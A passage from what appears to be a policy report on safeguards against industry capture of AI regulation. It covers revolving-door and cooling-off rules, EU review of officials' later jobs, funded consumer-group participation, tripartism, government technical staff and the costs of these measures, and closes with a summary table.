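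Former officials can easily advise clients without registering as lobbyists. Tom Daschle, a former leader of the Senate Democrats, lost his seat in 2004 and advised clients for about a decade before he registered in 2016. If cooling-off rules push more people into unregistered advising, the registers will show fewer lobbyists while companies still get the advice.

*Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) examines US state utility regulators and the laws that restrict their later employment in industry. Commissioners in states with these laws were less likely to take private-sector jobs after leaving office, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. States that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that explain part of this pattern. Even so, the pattern fits the usual objection that people with valuable skills will avoid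 a post that limits their next job. That objection is stronger for AI than for utilities because AI developers pay far more than governments do.

A one-year ban may also be too short, since it would only delay the use of connections that last longer. Former Senate aides lost income when their old bosses left office, which suggests that their contacts had stayed valuable until then. Logeart found the clearest gains from meetings under the previous Commission, often years before the request.

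The EU relies more on case-by-case review. Commission staff must report any new job they take within two years of leaving, and the Commission can forbid it or attach conditions. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* describes a former competition official whose new employer wanted them to work on a case before the Commission, which the Commission refused to allow. Anjinho has also examined how 15 EU agencies handle such moves. Reviewers can let a safety researcher join a university but stop her from lobbying for a developer, provided they understand both jobs. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said US conflict reviews are less rigorous for AI than for older industries because ethics offices do not know the companies or the roles within them.

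### Counterweights

The safeguards discussed so far restrict industry's lobbying or make it public, but a government can also strengthen the groups on the other side. Haeder and Yackee argue that White House reviewers treat lobbying as a signal, and are less likely to change a rule when groups with opposing interests both lobby, because a concession to one side would anger the other. If they are right, a consumer group may protect a rule just by asking for a meeting too.

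Some governments pay for such participation. California's utilities regulator reimburses consumer groups for their work on its cases, but only if it finds that they made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. The regulator therefore has to judge whether a group influenced the decision, which is hard for outside researchers to do. Its payments show that officials used the groups' arguments at least sometimes, though a regulator may also be more generous to groups it agrees with. The FTC ran a similar programme in the 1970s, and business critics said it was paying its allies.

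In Europe, ANEC and BEUC's *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024) proposes enough public funding for consumer groups to take part fully in standards work, including at the international level, and a right for them to chair technical committees. It also proposes free access for other civil society groups that the Commission names, as long as they contribute actively. Both organisations receive EU funding, so they would benefit from the funding proposal. Their argument that the right to take part does not ensure effective participation is still a good one, since a group with one expert cannot follow five working groups.

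Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious version, called tripartism, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A public interest group would see all the information the regulator has, sit in on its negotiations with a firm, and have the same right as the regulator to sue the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite reasoned that regulators often get better results by cooperating with firms than by prosecuting them, but that friendly, repeated dealings also make capture easier. A third party that can sue makes overly lenient deals harder to reach. Other groups could compete for the seat in case the first was captured.

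Neither the AI Act nor the US state laws on advanced AI give any group these powers. The Code of Practice process instead gave providers their own workshops, and the other participants never received the minutes. A trial would be difficult because the group would learn trade secrets and perhaps details of dangerous model capabilities, and a group that needs publicity might wreck a useful agreement to get it. The case for tripartism is mostly theoretical.

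Technical staff inside government reduce the need to ask companies for expertise. Wei and colleagues recommend full funding for NIST and more public investment in AI infrastructure. The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is a small example of the value of such staff, because someone at the Commission had to notice that the standard and the AI Act use "risk" in different senses. But a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical knowledge sometimes makes offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation, which may be an improvement. The same person warned that companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else.

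### What the safeguards cost

Delay is the most common complaint about safeguards, and it is often overstated. The Commission's four-week comment period on its detailed regulations is short compared with the years it takes to write a harmonised standard. Lobbying can also cause delay. The Center for Progressive Reform found that 12 percent of the White House reviews that involved outside lobbying ran past the 120-day maximum. Speed matters more when a new model creates a danger that existing rules do not cover. An agency could then issue a temporary rule and take comments while it is in force. Wei and colleagues call for research into ways to consult people without unduly slowing AI policy.

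The loss of candour from disclosure is harder to measure. ACUS notes that private meetings allow franker discussion and that some people will share sensitive information only in private. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that disclosure improves preparation but increases conformity. Officials could publish the policy requests made at a meeting and withhold the technical details, since a request to weaken a rule is rarely a security secret.

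In AI, the most serious drawback of these safeguards is the loss of expertise. It comes mainly from cooling-off rules and strict independence requirements, since disclosure and funded participation do not exclude anyone.

### Matching safeguards to mechanisms

| Safeguard | Mechanism it addresses | Coverage of AI rules | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording contacts | Private persuasion | Broad in the EU, narrow in the US | Good that more lobbyists register; none that influence falls |
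| Publishing drafts and reasons | Unexplained changes | Binding US rules; most EU proposals, with exceptions for urgency | Good that agencies reply; weak that they decide differently |
| Balanced membership | One-sided advice | AI Act forum and panel; few US bodies | Weak, a handful of cases |
| Cooling-off periods | Sale of connections, hope of a job | General limits on senior officials | Moderate that careers change; none on the content of rules |
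| Funded participation and tripartism | Information capture | Small EU grants for standards | Suggestive for funding; theoretical for tripartism |
| Technical staff | Dependence on company information | AI Office, national testing institutes | Anecdotal |

The ratings are low partly because most studies measure whether people complied with a safeguard, and few measure what happened to the rules. The text can move towards the companies' position even when the log is complete and the committee is balanced. Agenda-setting, the mechanism that Wei and colleagues' experts named most often, has no row because no safeguard addresses it directly. The EU's meeting records come closest, since they cover talks held before a draft exists. US rules deliberately do not cover that stage.
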